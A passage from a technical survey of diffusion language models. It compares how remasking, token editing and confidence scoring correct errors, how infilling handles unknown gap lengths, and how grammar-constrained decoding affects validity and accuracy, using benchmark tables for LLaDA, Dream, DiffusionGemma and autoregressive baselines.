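With $\sigma = 0$, ReMDM is the ordinary sampler. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, half of them masked, and the next step should leave 40 masks. On average, the ordinary sampler fills 10 positions, while ReMDM with $\sigma = 0.04$ remasks two of the 50 written tokens and fills 12, which also leaves 40 masks. The network therefore receives inputs with the same masking levels as under the ordinary sampler.

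Remasking adds no compute to each step, but the model has to write some tokens twice, so the method helps most when the model is given extra steps. One version, ReMDM-loop, first writes most of the text, then repeatedly remasks and rewrites a small share of it before finishing. Another, ReMDM-conf, is more likely to remask tokens that the model wrote with low confidence.

The measured gain on reasoning is small. On Countdown, with answers of up to 32 tokens, ReMDM raised LLaDA-8B's score from 45.2% to 46.1%. With an older remasking method, the model scored 44.8%.

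### Learning which tokens to doubt

Random remasking often removes correct tokens. ReMDM-conf instead relies on how confident the model was in each token when it wrote it, and that confidence can be outdated. For example, the 3 in the corner may have looked plausible when the grid was almost empty.

*Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains the network to score tokens against the current text. The method, PRISM, defines a token's quality score as the probability the model should give it if only that position were masked. A plain masked model can compute this, but it needs a separate pass for every position. PRISM adds a small output layer that estimates all the scores in the same pass that predicts the masked tokens.

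To train this layer, PRISM masks part of a text and lets the network fill some of the gaps. If the network turns "Anna □ to □ in □" into "Anna relocated to □ in □" and the original word was "moved", the label $b$ for that position is 0. If the network wrote "moved", the label is 1. The loss for a score $g$ is

$$-b\log g-(1-b)\log(1-g)$$

If "moved" is right in 60% of the training texts with this context, the average loss is lowest at $g = 0.6$, the probability PRISM is meant to learn. During generation, the sampler remasks the lowest-scoring tokens at each step while filling other positions.

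In a Sudoku example with three wrong digits, the trained model gave low scores to those three and scores near 0.99 to the others. It also solved more puzzles than plain sampling or ReMDM after only a few passes through the training data. For LLaDA-8B, the training took about 360 GPU-hours on Python problems. These are the resulting scores on two sets of programming tasks:

| Sampler | HumanEval, 256 steps | HumanEval, 512 | HumanEval, 1,024 | MBPP, 256 steps | MBPP, 512 | MBPP, 1,024 |
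|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masked diffusion | 25.6% | 34.1% | 36.6% | 18.2% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
| ReMDM | 26.2% | 34.8% | 42.5% | 19.7% | 28.5% | 32.9% |
| PRISM | 28.0% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 21.8% | 29.1% | 32.3% |

PRISM beats random remasking on both tests with 256 and 512 steps, but the two do about equally well with 1,024. ReMDM-conf scored the same as plain sampling on HumanEval at all three step counts, which suggests that old confidence scores help little there. For each remasking method, Kim and colleagues reported the best result from several remasking rates, so those scores are slightly optimistic.

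PRISM repaired 19 of 26 syntax errors on HumanEval, including an "elif" with no condition, which it changed to "else". It also rewrote a correct sorting function into one that crashes when the list runs out. Another program had to read musical notes written with one or two characters, but its loop read one character at a time. PRISM didn't correct the loop. Each token made sense given the others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a score for single tokens can't fully capture such errors.

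A low score doesn't always mean an error. In "I □ to school", "school" is fine but gets a low score because many other words would fit. Remasking it does little harm but wastes computation. *Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, with a model that jointly predicts tokens and a confidence for each.

### Training on wrong tokens

In ordinary masked training, every visible token is correct and adds nothing to the loss. The network isn't trained to detect wrong visible tokens, so its predictions at those positions are unreliable. *The Confidence Shortcut* cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that the confidence of standard masked models is a poor indicator of errors in code. Their corrective training puts wrong tokens among the visible ones and trains the network to restore the right ones, which improved the model's corrections.

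Diffusion with uniform noise uses no masks, so the network has to evaluate every token it sees and can change any of them at every pass. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that tokens changed in the same pass can still conflict with each other. DiffusionGemma reduces this problem by limiting entropy and by feeding information from its previous predictions into the next pass. The second method accounts for 7.8 million of the model's 25 billion parameters.

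The best evidence that this kind of revision helps comes from the small Sudoku models, where uniform noise did much better than masking on hard puzzles. But being able to change any token doesn't ensure that a model makes the right changes. The same kind of model solved none of the 30×30 mazes, and DiffusionGemma still trails its autoregressive parent on mathematics and code.

### Token editing in LLaDA2.1

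LLaDA2.1 keeps the masks but lets the model overwrite tokens directly. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, use two confidence thresholds. In each pass, the network predicts the most likely token for every position in the block. The sampler then does two things at once:

- It fills a masked position if the predicted token's probability is above $\tau_{\text{mask}}$.
- It replaces a written token if the network prefers a different one with a probability above $\tau_{\text{edit}}$.

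For example, a model that writes two words at once might combine "They sell" and "She sells" into "She sell". In the next pass, the network conditions on "She" and may give "sells" a probability of 0.95. If $\tau_{\text{edit}}$ is 0.9, the sampler replaces "sell" with "sells". Editing needs no extra pass, but the model has to learn it, so Bie and colleagues trained on both masked and randomly replaced tokens throughout continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

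Editing also allows a lower $\tau_{\text{mask}}$, because the model can still change a hasty guess. "Speedy" mode uses a low threshold and relies on edits to fix mistakes, while "Quality" mode uses a higher one. The table gives scores for the 100-billion-parameter models, with tokens per pass in brackets. Ling-flash-2.0 is Ant Group's own autoregressive model.

| Test | LLaDA2.0 | LLaDA2.1, Speedy | LLaDA2.1, Quality | Ling-flash-2.0 |
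|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 60.0% (4.6) | 63.3% (5.4) | 63.3% (3.5) | 55.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 82.3% (2.7) | 84.2% (5.8) | 88.9% (3.3) | 87.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.5% (4.2) | 44.1% (6.5) | 45.4% (3.8) | 52.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 41.6% (3.3) | 37.1% (8.5) | 39.2% (4.7) | 40.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 88.4% (6.5) | 89.6% (13.8) | 89.6% (9.2) | 87.6% |
| Average of 33 tests | 72.4% (3.1) | 72.3% (5.9) | 73.5% (3.6) | 71.5% |

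The clearest benefit of editing so far is speed. Speedy mode nearly doubles the tokens per pass at almost the same average score. Part of the gain comes from correcting errors, which keeps the model's confidence high. Bie and colleagues observed that an uncorrected error lowers a diffusion model's confidence in later tokens, so it generates fewer of them at a time.

The gain in quality is harder to interpret, because LLaDA2.1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, unlike LLaDA2.0. A cleaner comparison used the same LLaDA2.1 weights in Speedy mode and changed only whether the model could edit finished blocks. Allowing these edits raised the 100B model's average on ten tests from 70.7% to 72.7% and its AIME score from 63.3% to 70.0%, or two more problems out of 30, but reduced tokens per pass from 5.8 to 5.1. The 16B model gained only 0.6 points on average.

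Bie and colleagues warn that Speedy mode can give poor results in open-ended chat, and that a very low $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ produces rough drafts with stuttering repetitions that editing only partly removes.

Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, criticises the editing rule because it replaces a wrong token only if the network gives one alternative a high enough probability. Suppose a Sudoku cell contains a 3, and the network now gives the 3 a probability of 0.02 and two other digits 0.49 each. With a threshold of 0.5, the 3 stays because neither alternative passes. Yao proposes masking suspect tokens instead, which would remove the 3 and let the network choose a digit later. Yao also argues that a wrong replacement distorts later predictions, and that random tokens in training don't resemble the systematic errors models make.

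### The theory of generating first and editing later

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* gives a theoretical argument for this approach, which it calls generate-then-edit. The model writes a draft with many tokens per step, then repeatedly rereads the whole draft and rewrites the positions where it is confident. Tokens changed in the same round are still predicted independently, but each prediction in the next round takes the others' new values into account, which can restore dependencies lost in the first draft.

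The paper gives a condition under which this process settles down. Let $A_{ij}$ be the largest effect that changing token $j$ can have on the next value of token $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If these effects add up to at most $\alpha < 1$ for every token, the distance to a single final distribution shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ in each round. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten rounds would remove 99.9% of the initial distance. Editing saves time if these rounds take less time than the decoding steps they replace.

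The condition is least likely to hold when tokens depend strongly on each other, as in Sudoku and long addition, which is also where correction matters most. Suppose the draft is "New Angeles" and the network predicts each word from the other. If it updates both positions in the same round, it replaces "New" with "Los" to match "Angeles", and "Angeles" with "York" to match "New", producing "Los York". The next round changes this back to "New Angeles". Each word completely determines the other in this example, so $\alpha$ is 1.

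The proof also leaves out the effect of a token on its own next value. If no position ever passes the editing threshold, the draft never changes, so every $A_{ij}$ between different tokens is zero. The stated condition then holds, but different drafts never converge. The theorem needs another assumption to rule this out.

Even when the process converges, it may converge to the wrong distribution. The paper guarantees the right one only if the tokens edited together are independent given the rest of the text, which assumes away much of the original problem. The theory shows how editing could restore lost dependencies but doesn't prove that it will.

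The paper also reports a pilot on the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0-mini, fine-tuned for editing on 308,000 examples:

| Version | Average of 11 tests | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 71.5% | 3.34 |
| Separate editing pass after each writing pass | 73.3% | 1.05 |
| Writing and editing in the same pass | 72.6% | 3.20 |
| Same pass, with no minimum confidence for edits | 68.9% | 6.03 |

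The average gain in the second row comes entirely from GPQA, the science test, where the score rose from 28.8% without editing to 48.5% with it. The other ten tests average 75.8% both with and without editing. The 28.8% looks like an anomaly, since Bie and colleagues report 47.8% for the same model without editing.

With a separate editing pass, the score on one set of competition mathematics problems rose from 89.0% to 93.8%, and on another, OlympiadBench, from 59.9% to 67.9%. Scores on two coding benchmarks fell, from 31.5% to 24.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 83.8% to 78.9% on MBPP. The extra training examples could account for some of these changes, so the pilot is weak evidence that editing improves accuracy.

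### Errors that survive

*The Confidence Shortcut* tested several correction methods on its hardest addition problems, in which a carry has to pass through at least 28 columns. It used two models, one trained with random masking and the other with PUMA, the method that concentrates on confident predictions.

| Correction method | Random masking | PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 90.1% |
| ReMDM, three schedules | 99.1–99.3% | 90.9–93.1% |
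| PRISM | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| Mask part of the finished answer and rewrite it | 99.7% | 96.5% |
| Re-score every digit of the finished answer | 100% | 99.9% |

The best ReMDM schedule removed about 30% of PUMA's errors, and PRISM removed about half. Remasking by confidence misses many carry errors because these models often make them with high confidence. The model trained with PAPL stayed at about 3% with every method.

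Re-scoring every digit nearly solves the problem. The procedure masks each of the 33 digits in turn, checks how probable the current digit is given the other 32, and replaces the least probable one. It repeats this until the digit it picks no longer changes, for up to 33 rounds. Once the lower digits are in place, the model can compute the carry from the neighbouring column and give a wrong digit a low probability. But each round changes at most one digit and needs 33 passes, as many as generating the whole answer did.

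The same procedure barely helped on mazes with corridors of at least 60 cells. Accuracy stayed at 93.0% with random masking and rose from 67.5% to 68.5% with PUMA, although both models scored at least 98.5% when they filled cells in the dead-end order. The difference is that maze errors come in groups. In 80% of the failures examined, the wrong cells formed one continuous path, and 96.8% of the open cells next to a wrong cell were also wrong. If the model has marked a whole corridor as off the path, masking one cell leaves visible its wrong neighbours, which support the same wrong answer.

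This probably limits PRISM too, since its score estimates the same probability that re-scoring computes exactly. The music program failed in a similar way. To fix such errors, a model has to revise many tokens together and evaluate the result as a whole, as Yu and colleagues' draft refinement does on Sudoku.

### Corrections in a chain of thought

An autoregressive model can't alter its earlier text, but it can write that a step was wrong and continue from a better one. Most tests score only the final answer, so the mistake can stay in the text. The model can also replace a whole line of reasoning by starting the argument again. But every correction takes more tokens, and the model still has to detect the error. Bie and colleagues themselves say that autoregressive models are less affected by accumulating errors and can correct their mistakes through long chains of thought.

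Like autoregressive models, diffusion models can correct a mistake by writing more text after it. In one example from *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the diffusion model LLaDA-flash tracked three football players as they swapped positions. It put two of them in the same position, wrote "Wait — that can't be", went through the swaps again and reached the right answer. It left the original mistake in the text.

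No published experiment seems to compare how well diffusion and autoregressive models correct their own mistakes on reasoning tasks with equal computation. The LLaDA2.1 results don't provide this comparison because they don't match total computation, and one of the autoregressive baselines, Qwen3-8B, ran with its thinking mode off, which removes much of its opportunity to correct mistakes.

The nearest comparison is Wang and colleagues' test on ordinary text. They trained no new models but reused an autoregressive and a masked diffusion model with the same architecture to write texts of 1,024 tokens. MAUVE, the measure they used, shows how closely generated text resembles human text, with 1 as the best score:

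| Model and sampler | 1,024 passes | 2,048 passes | 4,096 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.760 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Masked diffusion, no remasking | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Masked diffusion with ReMDM | 0.403 | 0.610 | 0.656 |

Remasking made a large difference and let the diffusion model benefit from extra passes. PRISM later reached 0.510 with 1,024 passes. But the autoregressive model still did better with a quarter of the passes ReMDM needed for its best score. Each of its passes also takes less computation because it can reuse stored results. With equal computation, the autoregressive model's lead on this test would therefore be larger, even though it made no corrections.

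## Are they better at filling gaps and keeping to a required format?

Masked diffusion models can fill gaps without special training, but they do badly if the number of masks doesn't match the length of the missing text. Versions that can adjust the length do as well as autoregressive code models on one-line gaps and slightly better on longer ones. Diffusion models have no such advantage in keeping to a required format. When software enforces the format, both kinds of model produce valid output almost every time, and the better autoregressive models still get more answers right.

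### Two ways to fill a gap

To fill a gap, a masked diffusion model takes as input the text on both sides with masks in between, as in "Anna □ □ Rome in May". Its training inputs have the same form, so the usual sampler works unchanged.

A left-to-right model would have to fill the gap before its input included "Rome in May". Developers get around this by rearranging some of the training texts. They cut a text into three pieces and move the middle one to the end, with marker tokens between the pieces, as in "Anna / Rome in May / moved to". The model still writes from left to right, but both sides of the gap now come before the part it has to write. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this a cumbersome workaround in *DreamOn*, but it is standard in code models, and the model can write as much as it needs to fill the gap.

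Block diffusion models usually can't attend to text past the current block, so they would presumably need a similar rearrangement to fill longer gaps. The gap-filling results below come from diffusion models that attend to the whole sequence.

### The length problem

Here is the end of a Python function with one line missing:

```
    for price, count in items:
        □ □ □ □ □
    return total
```

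If each name and symbol is one token, the missing line, `total += price * count`, fits the five masks exactly. With three masks, the model could write `total += price`, which runs but gives the wrong total. With seven, it has to fill two extra positions and might write `total += price * count + 1`. LLaDA fills surplus space with end-of-text tokens, but these don't help in the middle of a program.

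Wu and colleagues measured the damage on HumanEval-Infilling, which removes lines from solutions to the HumanEval tasks and runs the completed programs. They gave Dream-Coder-7B different numbers of masks, with and without their remedy, DreamOn:

| Masks in the gap | One line, plain | One line, DreamOn | Several lines, plain | Several lines, DreamOn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.9% | 88.7% | 5.5% | 50.2% |
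| 8 | 61.2% | 90.6% | 14.7% | 53.8% |
| 16 | 72.6% | 91.0% | 27.1% | 56.9% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 91.6% | 39.4% | 60.9% |
| 64 | 55.5% | 92.1% | 43.2% | 63.8% |
| True length | 93.3% | 91.6% | 69.0% | 66.6% |

The plain model's average score over the five fixed lengths is 38 points below its true-length score on one-line gaps and 43 points below on longer ones. Giving the model the true length also gives it a hint about the answer, so the last row is an upper limit that a user could not expect to reach.

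### Models that change the length

DreamOn adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, "expand" and "delete". If the model predicts "expand" at a masked position, the sampler replaces that position with two masks. If it predicts "delete", the sampler removes the position. To train the model to use these tokens, Wu and colleagues merged some runs of masked tokens into a single mask whose correct answer was "expand", and added up to 64 extra positions at the end of the gap whose correct answer was "delete".

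Fine-tuning took about five hours on eight GPUs. DreamOn recovered 93% of the average loss on one-line gaps and 72% on longer ones. Both tokens are necessary. Without "expand", the score on one-line gaps with four masks fell to 25.1%, and without "delete", the score with 64 masks fell to 37.8%. On longer gaps, DreamOn still does best when it starts with many masks, because it has to expand a short gap one position at a time.

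FlexMDM, from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion*, inserts masks as it goes and then fills them. Training deletes some tokens and masks others, so the network might receive "Anna □ Rome May". It predicts the masked word as usual and also estimates how many tokens are missing between each pair of neighbours. If $n$ tokens are missing at some point and the network predicts $g$, the loss there is proportional to

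$$g - n \log g$$

The average loss is lowest when $g$ equals the average of $n$. If similar texts have one missing token half the time and three the other half, the best prediction is two. During generation, the sampler inserts masks more often where $g$ is high.

Converting LLaDA-8B into a FlexMDM took three days on 16 GPUs. The model's code-infilling score rose from 52% to 65%, and its score on the GSM8K word problems rose from 58% to 67%. These figures aren't comparable with DreamOn's because DreamOn started from models specialised in code. Another method, Edit Flows, builds insertions, deletions and replacements into the generation process. A fourth, DAEDAL, needs no training and adjusts the length of an answer according to the model's confidence.

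### Comparison with autoregressive code models

Wu and colleagues also compared diffusion models with autoregressive models trained to fill gaps. All the diffusion models started with 64 masks. In SantaCoder-FIM, the third test, an answer is correct only if it matches the original Python code.

| Model | One line | Several lines | SantaCoder-FIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (autoregressive) | 73.0% | 45.7% | 76.3% |
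| Seed-Coder 8B (autoregressive) | 89.7% | 59.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (autoregressive) | 92.6% | 58.7% | 79.8% |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Dream-Coder 7B (diffusion) | 55.5% | 43.2% | 59.3% |
| Dream-Coder 7B with DreamOn | 92.1% | 63.8% | 79.0% |

With DreamOn, Dream-Coder matches the best autoregressive model on two tests and beats the best one by 4.5 points on longer gaps. Only the DreamOn models were fine-tuned further, on about 110,000 Python problems with solutions. The extra training seems to have taught the model how long the missing code should be but not much about code itself, because on HumanEval-Infilling the fine-tuned model does slightly worse than the plain one when both are given the true length.

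Diffusion models may be more useful when a text has several gaps. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, removed random stretches from C++ programs and asked autoregressive models to restore them. DeepSeek-Coder 33B produced a working program 69.8% of the time with one gap, 29.8% with two and 12.6% with three. A diffusion model could fill all the gaps together, using the text around each, but it would need the right length for each one. The experiment didn't include diffusion models, and programs with more gaps were also missing more code, so it shows only that there is room for improvement.

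### Checking tokens against a grammar

Many programs need a model's output in an exact format, such as JSON, which is widely used for structured data. With an autoregressive model, a parser works out after each token which tokens could come next in a valid text, and the software sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, if a JSON field must contain a whole number, the model can't start it with a letter. Because every allowed token leaves a valid way to complete the text, the output will be valid unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

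Enforcing a required format is harder with a diffusion model because the text may have gaps anywhere, and a token is acceptable only if some filling of all the gaps would make the text valid. Tokens written in the same step can also be acceptable separately but invalid together. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a number written with two tokens. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a decimal point is acceptable in either position, but a sampler that picks the token for each position independently can write "..".

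The simplest fix is to make the diffusion model write from left to right and use the existing checkers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* that this raised the share of valid JSON but took 65% longer on average. It also lowered LLaDA-8B's share of valid C++ from 74.2% to 66.3%. In one example, Dream repeated the same statement until it ran out of space.

### Finding the best valid text

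DINGO, from Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, handles formats that a finite automaton can check. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text token by token and changes state according to each one. For every position $i$ and state $q$, DINGO calculates the highest probability of any sequence of tokens that leads there:

$$W_i(q) = \max_{q',\,t}\; W_{i-1}(q')\,p_i(t)$$

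Here $p_i(t)$ is the network's probability for token $t$ at position $i$, and the maximum is taken over every pair of previous state $q'$ and token $t$ that leads to $q$. DINGO then picks the most probable final state from which the text can still become valid and traces its sequence back to the start.

Suppose the first position of the number is a decimal point with probability 0.6 or a 1 with probability 0.4, and the second is a decimal point with probability 0.7 or a 1 with probability 0.3. The most likely pair is "..", with probability 0.42, but it is invalid. A checker working from left to right would keep the first point and end up with ".1", which has probability 0.18. DINGO finds the most likely valid pair, "1.", which has probability 0.28.

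On a set of JSON tasks, DINGO raised the share of outputs that fit the required schema from 15–87% to 100% for all four models tested, and generation took at most 3% longer. On word problems whose answers are formulas, the share of valid formulas rose from 33–61% to 100%, but the share of correct ones rose only from 17–32% to 23–36%.

Dang and Ermon's method can also sample valid texts at random in proportion to their probability, and it adds about 4% to the running time. It recalculates the model's confidence after applying the constraint and uses the result to choose which positions to fill. On a test of function calling, in which the model has to write a correct command for another program, this recalculation alone raised Dream's score from 61.5% to 69.7%. Dream scored 22.4% without any constraint. LLaDA rose from 50.3% to 64.0% on the same test. On the test's public leaderboard, the autoregressive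 models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B score 70.8% and 80.1%.

### Programming languages

Programming languages allow brackets to be nested to any depth, which a finite automaton can't check. They need a context-free grammar, a set of rules in which one structure can contain others of the same kind. Mündler and colleagues check a partial text such as `int □ () { □ 2; }` by describing every text that could result from filling the gaps. If none of these texts follows the grammar, the sampler rejects the latest token and tries another. This example has a valid completion, `int main() { return 2; }`, so the model can continue.

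After too many rejections, the method completes the text with an arbitrary valid filling. This raised validity to at least 99% for C++, JSON and SMILES (a notation for molecules), but the share of working or correct answers rose by only 2.2 percentage points on average. Without the arbitrary fillings, 19% to 59% of the C++ programs were valid.

The method assumes that a gap can hold any amount of text, so the length problem returns. The brackets after `for` in a C++ loop usually need two semicolons, but the check accepts `for ( □ )` even when the gap is a single mask, and the program then can't be completed. Zhang and colleagues' method, LAVE, avoids this by testing actual fillings. It samples ten ways to fill the gaps before the last written token, using the network's own predictions, and accepts a new token if at least one of them can continue as a valid text. LAVE can reject a token that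 would have been fine, but it doesn't accept one that leads to a dead end. These are the results with one answer per problem:

| Model and method | Valid JSON | Correct JSON | Valid C++ | Working C++ | Valid SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, unconstrained | 85.4% | 46.9% | 74.2% | 16.3% | 66.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, Mündler and colleagues' check | 94.8% | 52.1% | 86.1% | 17.8% | 94.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, LAVE | 99.5% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 19.5% | 98.7% |
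| Dream-7B, unconstrained | 86.8% | 49.8% | 76.2% | 25.6% | 74.0% |
| Dream-7B, Mündler and colleagues' check | 94.9% | 51.5% | 87.6% | 29.1% | 95.1% |
| Dream-7B, LAVE | 99.0% | 54.4% | 96.0% | 33.5% | 99.4% |

LAVE took 3% longer than unconstrained generation on JSON and about 27% longer on C++, averaged over four models. All its invalid outputs had reached the maximum length, usually because the model was repeating itself. None of the models produced a correct molecule, although nearly all their formulas were valid with LAVE.

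### Repairing the damage from parallel writing

Many of the format errors come from writing several tokens at once. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps that Dream used for 256 tokens of JSON:

| Steps | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, LAVE | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.8% | 76.3% | 1.1% | 20.4% |
| 32 | 21.0% | 91.7% | 7.4% | 32.2% |
| 64 | 63.6% | 97.2% | 40.4% | 46.6% |
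| 128 | 86.8% | 99.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 256 | 97.4% | 100% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

At one token per step, Dream nearly always writes valid JSON without a grammar constraint, and adding one doesn't make its answers more accurate. The constraint helps when Dream generates more tokens per step, but it recovers only part of the loss from the faster generation, because a grammar doesn't check whether values are correct.

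Zhang and colleagues also ran both kinds of model at one token per step, each with a grammar checker:

| Model | Valid JSON | Correct JSON | Valid C++ | Working C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 99.6% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 26.8% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 100% | 54.8% | 98.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-8B (autoregressive) | 99.6% | 56.3% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 100% | 57.9% | 98.6% | 60.4% |

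The diffusion models are at least as good at producing valid text, but Qwen2.5 writes far more working programs. It writes many more than even Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights. These are older models, and the results may reflect their general ability more than how they generate text.

### Newer models and the order of fields

JSON allows the fields of an object to come in any order, but a finite automaton that accepts every order needs a separate state for each set of fields already written. That is at least $2^k$ states for $k$ required fields, or more than a million for 20. Earlier exact methods, including DINGO and Dang and Ermon's method, therefore fix the order in advance. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a running list of the fields written so far, so the same rules apply whatever is on the list.

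Allowing fields in any order greatly improved accuracy on 2,495 function-calling problems. DiffusionGemma's accuracy was 37.3% with a fixed field order and 81.6% with any order. LLaDA2.2, a newer model in the LLaDA2 series, rose from 72.7% to 81.6%. Every output fitted its schema in both conditions, so the fixed order, which is stricter than the format requires, was forcing the models into valid but wrong answers.

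DConstrain also reduces preparation time, which the generation times for DINGO don't include. With the field order fixed, the original DINGO typically needed 38 to 54 seconds to prepare one of these schemas, while DConstrain needed less than a second. On a collection of more difficult schemas, DConstrain could prepare only 81% to 83%, mostly because it doesn't support some features of the schema language. Checkers for autoregressive models have similar limits.

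Rigid formats suit parallel writing because much of the text is predictable. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives two examples, extracting data as JSON and correcting Python code, in which the model finished in two or three passes. An autoregressive model with a grammar checker can also save passes, because the software can write a token without running the network when the grammar allows only one. Diffusion's advantage should therefore be smaller when both models use a checker.

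### Rules that a grammar can't enforce

A travel plan can be valid JSON and use only listed flights, yet leave too few days for one city. Whether a checker can prevent such an error depends on how much it has to track, and Dang and Ermon's puzzle tests show both extremes.

For Countdown with three numbers, the automaton accepts only correct equations that use the available numbers and end in the target, so any text it accepts is a solution. With this constraint, Dream and LLaDA both went from about 54% to 100%, but the gain came from the automaton ruling out wrong answers, not from better reasoning by the models.

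For 4×4 Sudoku, the automaton has 21 states and checks only the layout and the given digits. Adding the row, column and box rules would make it exponentially larger. Accuracy still rose from 36.4% to 92.4% for Dream and from 19.8% to 79.6% for LLaDA, so most of their failures had been formatting or copying errors. The remaining errors are wrong digits in a correctly laid out grid.

To guarantee a correct result on larger puzzles and schedules, the checker would have to decide after every token whether the partial answer could still be completed, which is generally as hard as solving the problem. This is true for autoregressive models too, since the next digit is safe only if the rest of the grid can still be filled. For either kind of model, a program can instead check the finished answer and request another answer if it breaks a rule, but this can't guarantee a correct answer within a fixed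 number of attempts.
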